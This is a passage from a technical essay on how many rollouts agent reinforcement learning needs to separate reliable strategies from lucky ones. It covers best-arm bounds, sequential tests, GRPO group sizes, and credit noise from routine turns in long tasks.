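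*Learning the Distribution with Largest Mean* (Kaufmann and Garivier, 2017) distinguishes two versions of the problem. With a *fixed budget*, the number of pulls is set in advance and the goal is to minimize the chance of a wrong answer. With *fixed confidence*, the chance of a wrong answer must stay below some $\delta$ and the goal is to stop as early as possible.

For the fixed-confidence version, Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, proved a lower bound that applies to every method, however clever. Number the strategies so that $p_1 > p_2 \ge \dots \ge p_K$. For $\delta \le 0.15$, the expected total number of rollouts is at least

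$$\left[\frac{1}{d(p_1,p_2)}+\sum_{a=2}^{K}\frac{1}{d(p_a,p_1)}\right]\log\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta},\qquad d(p,q)=p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

$d(p,q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the average evidence one outcome provides about whether the success probability is $p$ or $q$. When $p$ and $q$ are close, it is approximately $(p-q)^2/(2q(1-q))$, so the bound scales with the inverse square of the gap, as the sample-size formula does. Each strategy adds a term to the bound, and the strategies closest to the best one add the largest terms.

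The bound comes from comparing the actual world with a hypothetical one in which a weak strategy is slightly better than the best one and everything else is unchanged. A method that is rarely wrong has to give different answers in the two worlds. Only rollouts of the changed strategy can distinguish them, so the method has to run that strategy often enough for the outcomes to differ noticeably.

If one strategy works 60% of the time and seven others work 50% of the time, the bound comes to about 830 rollouts for a 5% chance of error. For only two strategies, sampled equally often, Kaufmann and colleagues prove a tighter bound. At the same error level, it gives a total of about 21 rollouts for success rates of 90% and 50%, 420 for 60% and 50%, and 1,690 for 55% and 50%. The bound depends on the error level $\delta$ only through a logarithm, so reducing $\delta$ from 5% to 0.5% only roughly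 doubles these figures.

By the ranking calculation used for the table, 133 rollouts of each strategy, or 266 in total, would be enough to rank 0.6 above 0.5 correctly 95% of the time. This is fewer than the 420 in the bound because choosing 133 requires knowing the gap in advance, while the bound covers methods that must be right 95% of the time whatever the gap is.

Chen and Li (2015), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity for Best Arm Identification*, explain that when the gap $\Delta$ between two arms is unknown, methods can't in general match the $1/\Delta^2$ scaling that holds for a known gap, and need an extra factor of order $\log\log(1/\Delta)$. This factor grows very slowly, from about 0.8 for a gap of 0.1 to about 1.5 for a gap of 0.01, so the constants in front of it matter more for budgets of practical size.

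These bounds assume independent draws from fixed distributions, a single best arm, and an experimenter who can choose which arm to pull next. In agent training, a trainer who has to take whatever strategies the policy samples has less freedom, which can only raise the number of rollouts needed. The success probabilities also change as the policy is updated, so old rollouts gradually become weaker evidence.

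However, the bounds use only successes and failures, and a transcript contains much more information. If the log shows that a rollout failed because the package server was down, reading it may be more informative than dozens of further outcomes. Bhardwaj claims a similar gain from comparing compact summaries of whole transcripts, reporting 86% power to detect changed agent behaviour where a pass/fail test had none. But behaviour can change without changing the success rate, so to estimate reliability from transcripts, we need some way to know which of their features matter for success.

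### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

A *sequential test* checks the evidence after every rollout and stops once the evidence is strong enough. The classic version is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. Suppose we know that a strategy succeeds either 90% or 50% of the time and want at most a 5% chance of error either way. We start a running ratio at 1, then multiply it by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 after each success and by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 after each failure. We conclude that the success rate is 90% if the ratio reaches 19, or 50% if it falls to 1/19.

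The test stops and accepts a success rate of 50% if the first two rollouts fail, or 90% if the first six succeed. On average it takes about 8.6 rollouts if the true rate is 90% and 6.5 if it is 50%. A test with a fixed number of rollouts needs 13 to meet the same error limits.

The saving grows as the permitted error shrinks. Kaufmann and colleagues consider two arms with normally distributed payouts. The averages are known, but not which arm has which average. For small error probabilities, Wald's test needs on average a quarter as many samples as the best fixed-size test.

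This advantage depends on knowing the two averages. When they are unknown, Kaufmann and colleagues prove that the sequential and fixed-size problems are equally hard for normal payouts with known variances as the error rate approaches zero, and that the sequential problem is slightly harder for success-or-failure outcomes. In their simulations, which included pairs of success rates such as 0.2 against 0.1 and 0.51 against 0.5, the sequential method usually needed about twice as many samples as a fixed batch with the same error rate. As before, the fixed batch's size is already suited to the problem. A sequential test finds the right size by itself, which may be worth the extra samples when a task's difficulty is unknown.

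Checking an ordinary significance test after every rollout and stopping at the first significant result raises the error rate above its nominal level, because each check is another chance for a false positive. In the simulations, a stopping threshold designed for a single check exceeded the nominal error rate on hard problems. A traditional correction for repeated checks kept the error rate down but took about three times as long as the better methods on a hard problem. The best compromise was a threshold that rises very slowly with the number of samples.

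Bhardwaj reports that Wald's test cut the number of agent trials by 78%. This is compatible with the pessimistic results above, because in his setting the user specifies the acceptable success rate and the size of the drop worth detecting. A trainer comparing strategies that the policy has just produced has neither number in advance.

### Agents that draw lessons from one outcome

Some agents learn by writing notes after a run and reading them before the next one, without any change to their weights. Such an agent can turn a single outcome directly into a rule. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested how much chance affects these notes.

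The experiment used 256 invented situations, each with a routine task and two interchangeable tools. A log showed each tool's results over its last 180 to 365 runs, in which the better tool succeeded 80–93% of the time and the worse one 50–70%. A scripted previous run used one of the tools, and the experimenter set the outcome to either a success or a temporary error. A language model then wrote a lesson from that run, following instructions adapted from ReasoningBank, a published method for giving agents a memory of past runs. A new session of the same model read the log, the result of the previous run and one note, and named the tool it would call first. Eleven models gave 90,084 answers, and Nakayashiki fixed and published the analysis plan beforehand.

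One more outcome should hardly matter when the log already holds hundreds of runs. In one sample situation, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse tool in 145 of 240. Another failure would lower the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, still well above the other tool's 60.4%.

However, when the better tool failed by chance and the models read the lesson written from that failure, they chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases. When they read an irrelevant note instead, the rate was 0.4%, although they saw the same log and knew about the same failure. The lesson had this effect only alongside the reported failure. When the same lesson accompanied a report that the better tool had just succeeded, the rate was 0.2%.

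Only part of the 11.6% is plain error. In half of the situations, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and the lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points. In the other half, the effect was about 18 points, but without that statement it was reasonable to suspect that the tool was still broken. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after these lessons, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39.1% of the time.

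A lucky success of the worse tool had almost no effect. The models chose the worse tool in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. Nakayashiki suggests that the writing instructions may explain the asymmetry. After a failure, the model has to explain why the run failed and how to prevent this, which presupposes that something was wrong with the decision. After a success, the log contains evidence against the worse tool. The experiment did not test this explanation. The scripts also differed in that the agent gave a reason when it chose the better tool but not when it chose the worse one.

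The models in this study had hundreds of recorded runs that contradicted the lucky one. A GRPO update uses only its current group of rollouts and reinforces a lone success in it, so the study doesn't show that lucky successes are harmless in training. The study is also a single-author preprint about invented choices between two tools, in which each model read one lesson once.

Two changes to the writing instructions lowered the 11.6%. Asking the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand lowered it to 7.5%. Using the same instruction after successes and failures, with an explicit option to recommend no change, lowered it to 3.1%. But every failure in the experiment was a chance event, so we don't know whether these instructions would also make a model slower to notice a broken tool, which can look the same as bad luck after a single failure.

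## What repeated updates over many tasks add

The figures in the last section are for deciding which of two strategies is better on one task. Training never requires that decision, because a run consists of hundreds of small updates on rollouts from many tasks. Together, these updates could average out the luck, even if each group of rollouts is too small to tell the strategies apart.

### Why luck should average out

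If a weak strategy succeeds by luck and an update makes it more likely, the policy will try it more often. The new rollouts are independent of the earlier success, so they succeed at the strategy's true rate, which is low, and later updates make the strategy less likely again. On average, then, the updates favour the strategy with the higher success probability. If each update is small and its errors are unrelated to earlier ones, the errors largely cancel over many updates while the average effect builds up, so the policy can shift toward the more reliable strategy even when no single task has enough rollouts to identify it.

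The argument depends on retesting, which a fixed log of past attempts doesn't allow. Some methods train a model to imitate logged attempts labelled with their outcomes, then ask it for a good outcome. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) show in *You Can't Count on Luck* how such a model can copy lucky choices, using a gambling game in which one action always earns a reward of 1 and two others can win or lose. Suppose a gamble wins 3 half the time and loses 3 otherwise. Its average reward is zero, but every logged attempt that earned 3 was a gamble, so a model asked for a reward of 3 will gamble.

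Their other example is Connect Four against an opponent that plays optimally except for a small chance of not blocking the rightmost column. The agent can guarantee a win by playing well to the end, or it can try to stack four pieces in that column and hope the opponent doesn't block. A model asked for a quick win would learn to stack pieces in that column.

The problem is milder when returns are only 0 or 1, because a lucky success can't score higher than one from a reliable strategy. If a log has equal numbers of attempts by a strategy that works 90% of the time and one that works 50% of the time, about 64% of the successes come from the better strategy. A model that imitates those successes will use the better strategy about 64% of the time, and further passes over the same log won't improve on that. If the trainer instead draws new attempts from the updated model each round, the odds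 of using the better strategy grow by a factor of 1.8 every time, and its share rises to 76%, 85% and then 91%. A small log may also contain a weak strategy only once, in a success, and more training on that log can't correct the overestimate.

### The expected update and its noise

Let the policy choose between two strategies, using the first with probability $\pi$ and the second with probability $1-\pi$. Training adjusts the log-odds $\theta = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is $1-\pi$ for a rollout that used the first strategy and $-\pi$ for one that used the second. Each rollout contributes this derivative times its return minus a baseline $b$. With a fixed baseline, the average contribution is

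$$\pi(1-\pi)(p_1-b)-(1-\pi)\pi(p_2-b)=\pi(1-\pi)(p_1-p_2).$$

The baseline cancels, and the result is positive whenever $p_1 > p_2$, however small the gap. If the trainer uses the group's own mean as the baseline, each rollout counts towards the mean it is compared with. This multiplies the average by $1-1/G$ but doesn't change its direction.

A single group can still push the wrong way. Suppose the policy uses both strategies equally often and the baseline is the true mean success rate $\bar p$. Writing $\Delta$ for $p_1-p_2$, each rollout contributes $\Delta/4$ on average, with variance $\bar p(1-\bar p)/4-\Delta^2/16$. By the normal approximation, the total over $N$ rollouts has the wrong sign with probability

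$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\Delta}{2\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)-\Delta^2/4}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The table gives this probability for groups of eight.

| Success probabilities | 1 group | 10 groups | 100 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 28% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 39% | 18% | 0.2% |
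| 0.55 and 0.5 | 44% | 33% | 8% |

(The approximation is rough for a single group. For 0.9 against 0.5, an exact count gives the wrong sign 7% of the time and an update of exactly zero another 4%.)

With a five-point gap in success rate, one group identifies the better strategy hardly more often than a coin flip would, but a hundred groups together identify it 92% of the time. Reaching 90% accuracy for success rates of 0.55 and 0.5 takes about 654 rollouts, the same total as the 327 per strategy needed to rank them on one task. With repeated updates, though, those rollouts can come from many tasks, as long as the same strategy is better on them.

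### How a run can settle on the worse strategy

The table assumes that the policy keeps using both strategies equally often. But in training, early errors affect what the policy samples later. If a few unlucky groups reduce the better strategy's share from 50% to 10%, 43% of later groups of eight won't contain it, and if its share falls to 1%, 92% won't. A group in which every rollout follows the worse strategy provides no evidence that the other is better, so correction gets slower as the policy drifts further toward the worse strategy.

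How often the error becomes practically permanent depends on the step size. Suppose each rollout moves the log-odds by $\eta$ times its contribution, where the learning rate and the averaging over the batch together determine $\eta$. When the success probabilities are close, the average movement per rollout is $\eta\pi(1-\pi)\Delta$ and its variance is about $\eta^2\pi(1-\pi)\,\bar p(1-\bar p)$. Both shrink by the same factor as one strategy takes over, so their ratio stays constant and we can use the standard result for a random walk with drift. Starting from equal shares, the probability that the better strategy falls to 1% before it reaches 99% is approximately

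$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(\dfrac{2\,\Delta\,\log 99}{\eta\,\bar p(1-\bar p)}\right)}.$$

The table below applies this to success probabilities of 0.55 and 0.5. The first column expresses $\eta$ as the share the better strategy reaches after one success, starting from 50%. The last column shows how long the average drift takes to bring that share to 99%.

| Share after one success | Chance of settling on the worse strategy | Rollouts to reach 99% |
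|---|---|---|
| 53% | 2% | 4,300 |
| 56% | 14% | 2,200 |
| 62% | 28% | 1,100 |

Halving the step size doubles the number of rollouts but cuts the risk from 14% to 2%. For 0.9 against 0.5, the risk is negligible at all of these step sizes. So the averaging argument holds for large differences, but for small ones it holds only if the policy changes slowly.

If two options are equally good, such as taking or skipping a step that makes no difference to success, $\Delta$ is zero and the formula gives a probability of one half. On average, the updates neither reinforce nor remove such a step, but their noise can still turn it into a habit. For example, an agent may always delete the cache by the end of training only because of this random walk.

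### Where the argument can fail

The policy can retest a lucky strategy only if it sees the same task again, or one where the same strategy applies. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents in two domains that differed greatly in how often tasks were repeated. Their agent for AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, attempted each of 90 training tasks 32 times at each of 90 steps, or 2,880 rollouts per task. Their software-repair agent made about three passes over 5,639 tasks, with 16 rollouts per task each time, or about 47 rollouts per task. If the policy splits those 47 rollouts evenly between two strategies, it has enough to rank success rates of 70% and 50% correctly nine times out of ten, which takes 38 rollouts in total. Ranking 60% and 50% as reliably would take 162.

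More passes over the same tasks help only up to a point. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained language models on single-turn mathematics problems, keeping the total volume of training constant while varying how often they repeated each problem. Up to 25 repetitions did no significant harm, but at 100 the models overfitted.

Evidence from different tasks adds up only for strategies that the tasks share. Checking boundary conditions, for example, gets tested in every repository, but a workaround for one project's build system gets tested only in that project. If a strategy helps on some tasks and hurts on others, the combined update reflects its average effect across the training tasks until the policy learns to distinguish the two kinds of task. How well training transfers depends on the domain. Tan and colleagues found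 that training on mathematics improved scores on other mathematics benchmarks but barely changed code and science scores, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

A strategy that the policy never samples gets no evidence, since the expected update is proportional to $\pi$. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, also on single-turn reasoning, when they trained models to recover from errors planted in a partly written solution. At first the models almost never recovered. A larger group raises the chance of seeing a recovery, but it takes more compute and, as Li and colleagues point out, doesn't change how rarely the model attempts one. Instead, they showed the model the corrupted passage next to the original, had it write a repair, and then trained it to produce such repairs without seeing the original. Adaptive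 allocation, the subject of *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026), has the same limit, since giving hard tasks more rollouts only helps if the policy sometimes does the right thing.

A policy can also stop exploring partway through training. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language-model agents on four environments, using 16 rollouts from each of 8 starting states per step. On a bandit task (choosing between options with random payouts) and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the agents improved early and then collapsed. Their reasoning in the bandit task was varied at first but later settled into repetitive templates. Once the gradients had spiked, the agents were unlikely to recover. The spread of returns often dropped well before performance did. In one setting, it fell sharply at step 40, while the average return didn't fall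 until step 90. Training only on the half of the starting states with the most variable returns avoided the collapse in that setting.

The study shows that a policy can lose, within about a hundred updates, the variety that the averaging argument depends on, and may not regain it. It doesn't show that the surviving templates were lucky ones. The tasks also had at most five turns, and the three that allowed close control used a model with only half a billion parameters.

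### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

The derivation above used $r-b$ as the advantage, but standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. With 0/1 returns, this never reverses the expected update on a single task. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of rollout $i$. In a group with $k$ successes,

$$\sum_i A_i g_i=\sqrt{k(G-k)}\,(\bar g_{\text{success}}-\bar g_{\text{failure}}),$$

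where the two terms in brackets are averages over the successes and over the failures. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) describes the same thing in terms of pairs. Without clipping, the update is a positively weighted average over all success–failure pairs in the group, and each pair raises the probability of its success and lowers that of its failure. In expectation, the difference in brackets always points towards a higher success rate on that task.

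However, the division changes the relative weight of each task. In groups of eight rollouts, a given difference between two strategies gets 1.33 times as much weight on a task the policy solves 5% of the time as on one it solves half the time. This ratio approaches 2.3 as groups get larger.

Dividing by each group's standard deviation can reverse the combined update. Suppose there are equal numbers of hard and medium tasks, and one strategy is 4 points better on the hard ones and 5 points worse on the medium ones. It is slightly worse overall, but the update with the division favours it. More rollouts won't fix this, because the error is in the average update. Trainers avoid it if they skip the division or use groups of two, where the standard deviation is always one half when one rollout succeeds and the other fails.

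### Group sizes in single-turn reasoning

A rough calculation suggests that, for a fixed total number of rollouts, dividing them into a few large groups or many small ones makes little difference unless the groups are very small. With two nearly equal strategies and no division by the standard deviation, the noise variance for a fixed total is proportional to $G/(G-1)$, where $G$ is the group size. Groups of two therefore need almost twice as many rollouts as groups of 16 for the same precision, while groups of eight need only 7% more. The calculation ignores differences between tasks, which favour small groups because the same total then covers more tasks.

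Tan and colleagues tested groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 rollouts per problem on models with 7 billion parameters. For the same number of distinct problems, larger groups consistently gave a lower error, and 32 gave the lowest. But a group of 32 uses eight times as many rollouts per problem as a group of 4. When they compared runs by compute instead, small groups did better at low budgets and large groups at high ones. They explain this as a trade-off, since larger groups make each update less noisy but use more compute. Based on the noise calculation, the balance might shift because large differences between strategies show up even in noisy updates. A policy may resolve those differences early, leaving small ones that need more precise updates.

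According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the paper *It Takes Two* found that groups of two rollouts matched or beat groups of 16 on most reasoning benchmarks. The proposed explanation is that GRPO learns mainly from the contrast between better and worse answers, which doesn't require a precise estimate of the average. The pair formula above is consistent with this, because a large group's update is a weighted average of such contrasts.

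Groups of two also use nearly every rare success. On a task with a 5% success rate, 95% of successes are paired with a failure and so affect the update. But a single pair can't sort lucky strategies from reliable ones, because it affects the update only when it contains one success and one failure. All the sorting has to come from later updates. If the result holds up, it is good evidence that averaging over updates can do most of the sorting, at least for single-turn reasoning.

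Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) went in the other direction in *BroRL*, using 512 rollouts per problem. They argue that because probabilities must add up to one, an update that makes a sampled answer more likely takes probability away from others, including correct ones that no rollout sampled. A good answer can therefore become less likely just because it wasn't tried, which is the opposite error to reinforcing a fluke. In their model of a single update with one-token answers, an answer with probability $p$ contributes an expected $p^2(1-p)^N$ to the term that can cause this loss of probability, where $N$ is the number of rollouts and $(1-p)^N$ is the chance that none of them samples the answer. An answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of groups of 16 rollouts but only 0.6% of groups of 512.

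As predicted, in a simulation with 128,000 possible tokens, 10,000 of them correct, some correct tokens lost probability when groups were small, but none did when groups were very large. However, training ran for 1,000 steps at every group size, so the larger groups also had far more samples in total.

Liu and colleagues' experiment on a real model is more informative. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 training steps and continued training it with either 16 rollouts on each of 512 problems or 512 rollouts on each of 128 problems per step.

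| Rollouts per problem | Extra steps | Rollouts generated | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 535 | 10.4 million | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 107 | 11.2 million | 98.1 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 | 191 | 20.0 million | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

At a similar number of rollouts, models trained with the larger groups scored 0.6 points higher on mathematics and code and 1.3 points higher on puzzles, with a fifth of the update steps. Training also took less time, partly because the hardware generated samples about twice as fast when many shared the same prompt. With the larger groups, 62% of the samples were usable, compared with 41% for the smaller ones, because a group of 512 is less likely to contain only successes or only failures.

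Across more than 10,000 test problems, the average advantage at equal training time was a third of a percentage point. The difference was highly statistically significant, but the test measured variation between problems, not between repeated training runs. Liu and colleagues also raised the learning rate for the larger batches, and they tried no sizes between 16 and 512 on the real model. The result is modest evidence that a policy can stop improving with small groups and that large groups help it continue. It doesn't contradict the success of groups of two, since a model already trained for 3,000 steps probably has mostly small improvements left to find.

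### Group sizes in agent training

There is less evidence from tasks with many actions. In *Learning Without Critics?*, de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to classical control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart or making a simulated humanoid walk. The agents were trained from scratch on numerical observations, without a language model. With ten random seeds per setting and a million environment steps, groups of 8 generally did better than larger ones. Smaller groups allow more updates for the same number of steps, but the advantage mostly persisted when runs were compared by number of updates.

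This result probably does not hold for larger groups in general. The environments start from random states, so the episodes in a group differ in their starting conditions as well as in what the agent did. De Oliveira and colleagues suspect that grouping these unrelated episodes hurts the larger groups. Language-model agents normally start all rollouts in a group from the same state. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, with a method that gives credit to individual steps, the success rate on ALFWorld's household tasks rose from 95.0% with 8 rollouts per group to 97.7% with 16.

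Pu and colleagues make the best case for plain averaging in long tasks. They argue that small agents rewarded only for the final outcome stop improving because training uses too few rollouts per task and lets the policy drift. Many other researchers believe that outcome-only rewards soon stop working for small agents on long tasks, so they add rewards for partial progress or examples from stronger models. Pu and colleagues' method, CANOPY, uses large groups of rollouts for each task, keeps the hardest tasks in the training set, makes one update per batch of fresh rollouts, and adds a small KL penalty to keep the policy near the original model.

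One team trained a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, where an agent writes and runs code over dozens of turns and unit tests check the final state. The training run generated 259,200 rollouts, averaging 42.5 turns each, and took 42 hours on 64 GPUs. A rollout received a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. On 168 unseen tasks, the average success rate over four attempts rose from 32.4% to 83.2%. On a harder set that included apps absent from training, it rose from 19.7% to 66.1%.

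The agent also became more consistent. The original model solved 58.9% of the 168 tasks at least once in four attempts and succeeded in 55% of its attempts on those tasks. The trained model solved 93.5% at least once and succeeded in 89% of its attempts on them. If training had mainly reinforced flukes, we would expect a wide gap to remain between solving a task once and solving it regularly. The rollouts also got shorter during training, which suggests that the agent dropped some unnecessary steps, although Pu and colleagues didn't check whether individual actions were useful.

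To find out which parts of the method mattered, they retrained the model several times, changing one setting each time. They evaluated these runs with a lower turn limit, under which the full method scored 79.5%.

| Change to the method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 79.5% |
| Reward for the fraction of tests passed | 77.7% |
| Hardest training tasks removed | 73.5% |
| No KL penalty | 72.5% |
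| Groups of 8 instead of 32 | 63.1% |
| Two half-batch updates per batch of rollouts | 62.1% |

The run with groups of 8 scored 16.4 points lower than the run with groups of 32, but it had the same number of steps and so used only a quarter of the rollouts. Pu and colleagues explain the gap by the chance that a group is mixed, meaning that it contains both successes and failures. For a task with a 5% success rate, this chance rises from 34% with 8 rollouts to 81% with 32. However, four groups of 8 use as many rollouts as one group of 32 and produce the same expected number of successes, but an average of 1.35 mixed groups instead of 0.81. The higher chance that a large group is mixed is therefore not by itself a reason to prefer large groups when the total number of rollouts is the same.

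A larger group is more likely to include several successes, which can be weighed against many failures in the same update. At a 5% success rate, 83% of the mixed groups of 8 contain exactly one success, compared with 40% of the mixed groups of 32. Testing whether this matters more than additional passes over the tasks would require a comparison with equal numbers of rollouts. Pu and colleagues say they did not run one and call it the most important open check on their central claim.

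The KL penalty affects the risk of settling too early. Runs with and without it learned almost identically for the first half. After about step 70, the run without it lost most of the randomness in its choices and stopped improving on the development tasks, while the other kept improving. The run with two updates per batch also lost its randomness, but it differed from the main run in several ways, including noisier updates and twice as many of them, and Pu and colleagues can't say which was responsible. They estimate the noise from evaluation alone at about half a point, but each variant was trained only once, so we don't know how much the scores would vary between training runs. The 1.8-point difference for partial rewards is therefore only suggestive.

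The software-repair agent is a harder test of the averaging argument, because it had only about 47 rollouts per task and so little chance to retest anything specific to one bug. Pu and colleagues also removed every training task that came from a repository in the test set. The agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified still rose from 31.3% to 47.9%, and its success rate on issues it solved at least once in four attempts rose from 71% to 83%. Most of what it learned must have been strategies that work across many repositories, since a workaround for one bug or a trick for one codebase would not have helped on the test.

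## Why long tasks make credit noisier

In the averaging argument, each rollout was one choice between two strategies. In a long task, the agent makes dozens or hundreds of choices, and trajectory-level credit gives them all the same advantage, including those that had no effect on the outcome. Each update randomly raises or lowers the probability of these irrelevant choices. These changes average out to zero over many updates, but they add noise to each one.

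### Random pushes and useless habits

Suppose a rollout has 100 turns, and at each turn the policy is equally likely to choose either of two options. In five of these choices, the better option raises the chance of success by ten percentage points. The other 95, such as whether to list a directory before opening a file, make no difference.

A group of eight rollouts pushes each choice by the sum of the rollouts' advantages, each multiplied by +0.5 if the rollout took the first option and by −0.5 if it took the second. The squared advantages in a mixed group always sum to 8, so the push on an irrelevant choice has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8 \times 0.25} \approx 1.41$. The push towards a better option averages only about 0.4, with a similar spread. In a typical update, about three quarters of the irrelevant choices move further, in either direction, than an important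 choice moves on average.

If the policy hardly changes over 100 such groups, the pushes towards a better option add up to about 40, while those on an irrelevant choice typically add up to about 14 in either direction. The policy therefore learns the better option but keeps drifting on irrelevant choices.

The random-walk model in the last section showed that this wandering can turn a useless step into a habit, and it can do so quickly. With that model's middle step size, an agent choosing between two equivalent options comes to pick one of them 99% of the time after roughly 1,000 rollouts on average, while learning to prefer an option that is five points better takes about 2,200. So an agent can pick up useless habits before it learns smaller improvements. The returns can't undo such a habit, but a KL penalty works against it.

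### Critical turns, routine turns and decision density

In *Drowning in Routine*, Pernot and Retault (2026) calculate how much noise irrelevant choices add. They call a state *routine* if the return has the same probability distribution whichever action the policy might take, and *critical* otherwise. When the return is 0 or 1, a state is routine if every action the policy might take gives the same chance of success. For a coding agent, the state in which it decides whether a bug is in the parser or the optimizer is critical. Once it has decided to look at the test failures, its state is close to routine, because it makes little difference whether it runs the full suite or only the failing test.

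*Decision density*, written $\rho$, is the average number of critical states in a rollout divided by the number of turns. In the example above it is 5/100, or 0.05.

Let $u_t$ be the gradient of the log-probability of the action at turn $t$. A rollout with advantage $A$ contributes $A\sum_t u_t$ to the trajectory-level update. In a routine state, the choice of action carries no information about the return, so the average advantage is the same constant $c$ for every action. The average contribution of that turn is then

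$$\mathbb{E}[A\,u_t \mid s] = c\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s) = c\,\nabla\sum_a \pi(a\mid s) = c\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

The expected update therefore comes entirely from the critical turns. At the other turns, $A\,u_t$ averages to zero, but in any one rollout it is usually nonzero and shifts the update in a random direction. If these shifts are roughly uncorrelated across turns, their variances add, and the variance of the whole update grows in proportion to the number of turns.

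Step-level credit can avoid this noise. With a perfect *critic*, which gives the exact expected return from every state, each action's advantage is the skill term $Q-V$ from the earlier decomposition. This term is zero at every routine turn, so routine turns contribute nothing to the update from any single rollout.

Now add routine turns to a task while keeping its critical decisions the same. The signal (the average update) stays the same size under both methods. The noise (its standard deviation) stays constant for step-level credit but grows with the square root of the number of turns for trajectory-level credit. Hence

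$$\frac{\text{signal-to-noise ratio, step-level}}{\text{signal-to-noise ratio, trajectory-level}} \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho}}.$$

Averaging over $N$ rollouts improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of $\sqrt N$, so trajectory-level credit needs up to $1/\rho$ times as many rollouts to make up for the routine turns. At a density of $\rho = 0.05$, that is up to 20 times as many, so 160 rollouts would give an update as precise as 8 rollouts of the same five decisions with no routine turns between them.

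Noise in the credit assigned to routine turns also affects the critical decisions because all turns share the same model weights. If each decision had its own parameters, that noise would randomly change the model's behavior only on the routine turns.

### Why the factor of 20 is an upper limit

The full factor of 20 applies only if the policy is as undecided on routine turns as on critical ones. For a choice between two options, the noise from one turn is proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is 0.25 for an even choice and about 0.01 when the policy picks one option 99% of the time. If the 95 routine choices in the example were all this predictable, they would raise the variance of the update by a factor of only 1.75. Pernot and Retault point out that policies tend to become more deterministic late in training, which reduces the added variance. Even a useless action adds little further noise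 once the policy takes it almost every time.

Real turns are also rarely exactly routine. A choice that changes the success rate by half a percentage point is critical under the definition, but its signal is tiny, and a step-level method still has to deal with its noise.

The other main assumption is that the critic is perfect. If the critic makes random errors that average to zero, the noise they add to the update also grows with the number of turns. Pernot and Retault show that the advantage of step-level credit then scales as $1/\sqrt{\rho+\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma^2$ measures this extra noise per turn. Ignoring constant factors, a critic with $\sigma^2 = 0.05$ at a density of 0.05 would reduce the saving from 20-fold to 10-fold. Once $\sigma^2$ is much larger than the density, lowering the density further has almost no benefit. Systematic critic errors are worse because they push the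 update in a wrong direction, which more rollouts don't correct.

Learned critics for language-model agents have a mixed record. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier results for PPO, a standard algorithm that trains a critic alongside the policy. On ALFWorld's household tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a success rate of 54.4% with PPO and 72.8% with GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 80.4% with PPO and 77.6% with GRPO, a difference within the variation between training runs. PPO and GRPO differ in more than the critic, but the smaller model clearly did not get the benefit that a perfect critic would provide in theory.

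### A controlled test

Pernot and Retault tested the scaling in a toy environment, Diluted Doors, in which the agent makes four real decisions. Each decision offers four doors, one of them correct, and the final reward is the fraction of correct choices. The agent also passes through up to 50 routine states per decision, where it chooses among four equivalent paths. The density, or the fraction of turns that are real decisions, ranges from 1 (4 turns) down to 1/51 (204 turns). The policy was a small neural network with about 30,000 parameters.

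When measured with an exact critic before any training, step-level credit had a signal-to-noise ratio 2.30 times that of trajectory-level credit at a density of 1 and 17.41 times at a density of 1/51. A curve proportional to $1/\sqrt\rho$, where $\rho$ is the density, explained 99.9% of the variation in the logarithm of this multiple.

The effect on training was much smaller. At a density of 1, both methods took 76 to 78 updates to reach an average reward of 0.9. At 1/51, trajectory-level credit took about 225 updates and step-level credit about 102, and the confidence interval for the ratio was roughly 1.8 to 2.5. According to the curve fitted to these results, trajectory-level credit would need about 1.8 times as many updates at a density of 0.05. The 20-fold figure refers to the rollouts needed for an equally precise gradient, but training evidently doesn't need equal precision, since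 later updates can correct earlier errors. The signal-to-noise ratios also came from an untrained policy, and routine turns add the most noise when a policy picks all options almost equally often, as this one did.

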